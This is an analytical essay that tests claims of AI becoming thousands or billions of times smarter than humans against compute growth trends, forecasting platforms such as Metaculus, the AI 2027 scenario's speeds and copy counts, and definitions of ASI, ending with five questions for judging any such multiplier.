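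In their page on whether intelligence is a single quantity, Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power and that abilities can plateau. They see no reason for those plateaus to lie close to the human level. This is a sound answer to people who find reassurance in limits, but it doesn't support any particular multiple.

### Better equipment or a different kind of mind?

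Some critics accept that AI will outperform people but deny that it will have a superior kind of intelligence. In their view, it will do the same sort of thinking as a person, with the advantages of speed, memory and the ability to be copied. They also argue that experts can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so people should in principle be able to understand any result that an intelligent system reaches.

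An experiment with AlphaZero gives this view some support. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched inside the program for chess ideas missing from human games. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side, but AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to regroup its pieces on the other side. Four top grandmasters got better at finding the program's moves after studying examples of these ideas.

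So AlphaZero had knowledge that people lacked, and people could learn at least some of it. But the researchers kept only ideas they could first teach to another AI system, so the experiment could not show whether AlphaZero also had ideas that nobody can learn. It also involved only four people, all among the world's best players.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram notes that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words and asks whether a larger brain could handle millions. A mind with many more concepts might express in one thought what would take us a book to explain.

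The best reply to the critics is that a difference in equipment can matter as much as a difference in kind. In *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that what matters is whether machines can predict and steer the world. The chess computer Deep Blue found its winning moves very differently from Garry Kasparov and still beat him.

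Being able to understand something in principle is also of little use if doing so would take too long. The computer-checked version of the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally had 17.4 million lines. At ten seconds a line, a mathematician would need about 24 working years to read it. Even the shortened version, with 76,000 lines, would take about five working weeks.

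## Do the multipliers agree with the forecasts?

The multipliers and the forecasts roughly agree on dates, although Masayoshi Son's date once looked early and now looks late. Son expects AI 10,000 times smarter than humans by about 2034 or 2035, and several forecasters now expect AI to surpass top human experts before 2030. Whether they agree on the size of the gap depends on what the multiplier measures. For example, *AI 2027* describes a hypothetical system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person, runs in enough copies to do the thinking of 15 million researchers, and needs 4,000 times as much computation as a person to learn a skill.

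### The growth rates behind the multipliers

A forecast that gives two levels of intelligence and a date for each implies a growth rate. According to press accounts of his June 2024 talk, Son predicted that AI would be ten times as smart as a person in 2030 and 10,000 times as smart in 2035. To rise a thousandfold in five years, AI would have to become about four times as smart every year (1,000^(1/5) ≈ 4). The transcript's looser wording allows any yearly factor from 2.7 to 6.3. In October 2023 Son had allowed ten years for the same thousandfold rise, which requires only a doubling each year.

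Ray Kurzweil's billionfold multiplier corresponds to 10³⁵ calculations a second in 2045. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimated that the world's AI chips in early 2025 had the computing power of 10 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so the total was about 10²². To reach Kurzweil's figure in 20 years, computing power would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year.

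The table compares these rates with trends in computing. The two chip trends are Dean's forecasts for 2025 to 2027, and the others are estimates by Genewein and colleagues.

| Claim or trend | Growth per year | Years for a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Trend: computing power per dollar | 1.5 | 23 |
| Claim: Son, October 2023 | 2 | 13 |
| Trend: world stock of AI chips | 2.25 | 11 |
| Claim: Mo Gawdat, 2021 | 2.8 | 9 |
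| Trend: leading AI company's chips | 3.4 | 8 |
| Claim: Son, June 2024 | 4 | 7 |
| Trend: computation in the largest training runs | 4 | 7 |
| Claim: Kurzweil, 2005 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Trend: effective compute | 10 | 4 |

Gawdat's multiplier of a billion requires slower growth than Son's 10,000 because Gawdat allows 20 years for it. At Son's rate, AI would go from 10,000 to a billion times human intelligence in a little over eight years.

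If Son's number refers to computing power, it is modest. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach 10,000 times its level on the day of his talk by mid-2028, six years before his date.

By 2024, AI clusters already had 10,000 times the computing power of a single human brain, but hardly anyone would have called that year's AI superintelligent. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess is that the brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, about as many as one H100. Dean thinks OpenAI had a cluster of around 100,000 H100s that year, which would match the computing power of about 100,000 brains, or 1,000 to 10 million across Carlsmith's plausible range.

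If the number counts intelligence, the growth rate has no meaning, because no accepted scale allows anyone to divide one year's intelligence by another's.

Kurzweil's claim is about calculations, so it can be checked, but the answer depends on whether better algorithms count. At Dean's growth rate of 2.25 times a year, the world's chips would perform about 10²⁹ calculations a second in 2045. That is roughly 1,100 times Kurzweil's figure for all human brains, but about a millionth of the 10³⁵ he predicted. The chips would reach 10³⁵ around 2062, 17 years later than he predicted, or later still, since Dean expects chip production to grow more slowly after 2027. Effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, would grow by the same factor by 2038 at a rate of ten times a year, seven years earlier than he predicted.

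### Son's date in 2024 and now

When Son spoke in June 2024, his date was early by the standards of AI researchers. The median forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 2047, at least 12 years later.

Forecasting platforms were much closer to Son. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, using a definition that includes robotics. In 2020, their median was 50 years away. Another Metaculus question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, covers the time from "weak" AGI, an easier milestone, to superintelligence. The median in November 2024 was 42 months. Counting 42 months from 2031 gives 2034 or 2035, which matches Son's forecast.

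That sum is only a rough guide. Weak AGI should arrive before the AGI in the other question, which would make superintelligence arrive sooner. But adding medians tends to give too early a date when forecasts have long tails, and these forecasters gave an 11% chance that the step would take more than 50 years.

Since then most forecasts have moved earlier, while Son's has stayed where it was.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Around 2024 | Latest |
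|---|---|---|---|
| Son | ASI, 10,000 times smarter | About 2034 | About 2035 (June 2025) |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 (2023 survey) | 2042 (December 2024 survey) |
| Metaculus | AGI, including robotics | 2031 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | TED-AI | 2032 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (with co-authors) |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | None reported | About 2028 |

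The April 2030 date comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, as it stood after the AI Futures Project's November update. Forecasts can agree on a median and still be very uncertain. In an earlier snapshot of the question, with 1,421 forecasters, the median was November 2031, but the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2027 to April 2042.

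By July 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence had fallen to 30 months. That October, Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI in September 2027. Adding the two gives March 2030, about five years before Son's date, though the same caution about adding medians applies.

Son also expects a slower takeoff than most forecasters who model one, with five to seven years between AGI and ASI. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland gave a 60% chance in December 2025 that ASI would follow full coding automation within three years, and a 30% chance that it would follow within one. In *AI 2027*, AI goes during 2027 from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues thought this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, so their slow case takes about as long as Son's takeoff.

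The dates don't refer to equally capable machines, however. TED-AI only has to outperform top experts, while Son's machine would have to far surpass a genius. Someone who expects TED-AI in 2028 and a long period of improvement afterwards could also accept Son's date, but the dates don't support the figure of 10,000.

### What multiplier would a forecaster's milestone get?

None of the main milestones has an intelligence multiplier, but each can be expressed in meaningful units. The table does this for TED-AI and two definitions of ASI. The AI Futures Project's definition uses the spread among people, and Google DeepMind's has AI do in one year the work a large group would do in ten.

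| Unit | TED-AI | ASI (AI Futures Project) | ASI (DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill as a multiple of the best human's | Just over 1 | 2.5 or 16, in the example of research taste | No figure |
| Standard deviations above the median | Just over 6 | About 19 | No figure |
| Odds of beating the best human at chess | Just over even | About 50 to 1 | No figure |
| Speed | No figure | No figure | 10 times the group's |
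| Labour, in experts replaced | No figure | No figure | 200,000, for a group of 20,000 |

For the chess odds, the median professional is a typical grandmaster, rated about 2,500. Magnus Carlsen is rated about 340 points higher, so an ASI would need to lead him by twice that, or 680 points, which means odds of 50 to 1. The chess program Stockfish leads him by about 810 points, if its rating is comparable with his. Chess programs would then already meet the AI Futures Project's standard for ASI in chess, with odds far below 10,000 to 1.

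Son's 10,000 is far more demanding than these milestones in some units and less demanding in others. An AI with 10,000 times the skill of the best human would be hundreds of times beyond the AI Futures Project's ASI, even on the higher of its two figures. But 10,000 times the labour of one expert is a twentieth of what DeepMind's definition requires. If the number means odds of winning, Carlsen already has 10,000-to-1 odds against a casual club player at chess.

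### The speeds and copy counts in AI 2027

Among the forecasts, *AI 2027* and its supplements come closest to giving multipliers, since they include thinking speeds and numbers of copies. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3 in March 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues equate these copies to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This makes the company's algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because coding is just one part of research.

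In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Multiplying the two gives the labour of 15 million researchers, far more than DeepMind's 200,000 experts. Yet algorithmic progress becomes only 50 times as fast, because the company is short of computing power for experiments. Agent-4 also uses around 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn the same skill.

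So a journalist could truthfully describe Agent-4 as 50 times, 300,000 times or 15 million times a human researcher, or as 4,000 times worse than one. The scenario gives no multiple for the quality of Agent-4's ideas. For its successor, Agent-5, it uses differences in human ability instead of a multiple. In AI research, each copy is "twice as far beyond the best human genius" as that genius is beyond a typical OpenBrain scientist.

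The speeds and copy counts also depend on how a company chooses to run its chips. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the specialised chips he expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of one large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. In the second arrangement, each copy runs 30 times as fast, but the copies together produce about a fifteenth as much text. A company could switch between the two without changing the model's intelligence.

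Even Dean's own totals differ. His summary predicts about a million superintelligent copies running at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, while his detailed table has 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second. That is about 32 times human speed, assuming three quarters of a word per token and his figure of 10 words a second for human thought. Multiplying copies by speed gives the labour of 50 million people in the summary and 19 million in the table. Dean warns that these figures depend heavily on AI improving as quickly as it does in the scenario.

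By the same measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes at about four times human thinking speed (52.8 tokens a second), or ten times in fast mode. Dean's figure of 50 is therefore ambitious for the end of 2027, though much less extreme than 10,000.

Speed multipliers are little help in predicting how far AI will get. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of AI that makes research 100 times as fast in a field where people would have run into hard limits after five to ten years. The AI would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days. If the cost of training a given model normally halved every year, it would halve five to ten times in that period and then level off. The cost would fall by a factor of between 32 and about 1,000, however fast the research went.

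### Five questions for any new multiplier

Five questions are enough to tell whether a new multiplier has a definite meaning, and they work equally well on a forecast without a multiplier. The table applies them to Son's claim and to Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

| Question | Son, June 2024 | SAR forecast, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it count? | Intelligence, with no unit | Whether AI alone would do a company's AI research better than people alone |
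| Compared with whom? | Human intelligence, then any genius | A team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| By when? | About 2034 | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| On what evidence? | His own choice of number, and a comparison of linked AI systems to nerve cells | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, staff reports and extended trends |
| What would show it wrong? | For the date, no AI clearly ahead of the best people by the end of 2034; for the 10,000, nothing | At the end of 2027, the leading company would still prefer the human team |

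Son's claim fails because "times smarter" has no measurable unit, and most of its other problems follow from that. Even if AI is far ahead of every human in 2034, people still won't be able to tell whether it is 100 or 10,000 times smarter. But his date is a real prediction because it can turn out to be wrong.

The SAR forecast does much better, but it also has weaknesses. No company is likely to dismiss all its researchers as an experiment, so outsiders will have to judge what the company would prefer. Lifland and colleagues don't define a "substantial" slowdown, so people could disagree about whether a pause of a few weeks counts. Anthropic has also withheld much of the evidence behind METR's estimate.

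"Likely" is also vague. One outcome can't refute a forecast that gives a probability, but it can make the forecast less credible. Suppose "likely" means 70%, and a sceptic gives SAR in 2027 a 20% chance. If the year ends without SAR, the result favours the sceptic by 2.7 to 1, because the sceptic gave that outcome 80% and the forecasters gave it 30%. If SAR arrives, the result favours the forecasters by 3.5 to 1.

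Some evidence should come sooner. The AI Futures Project's full model, once adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median date of February 2027 for SAR. If SAR hasn't arrived by the end of that summer, that would already count against the model. The straight-line extrapolation assumes only that the recent pace continues, so it will lose its basis well before the end of the year if a later assessment finds that Anthropic has slowed towards its old pace.

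A claim can pass all five questions and still be wrong. Kurzweil's billionfold prediction passes them, but at present rates computing will be far too expensive in the mid-2040s for the prediction to come true. Son could make his number just as easy to check by predicting, for example, that by the end of 2034 an AI will make one ten-thousandth as many mistakes as the best human specialists on a published set of tasks.
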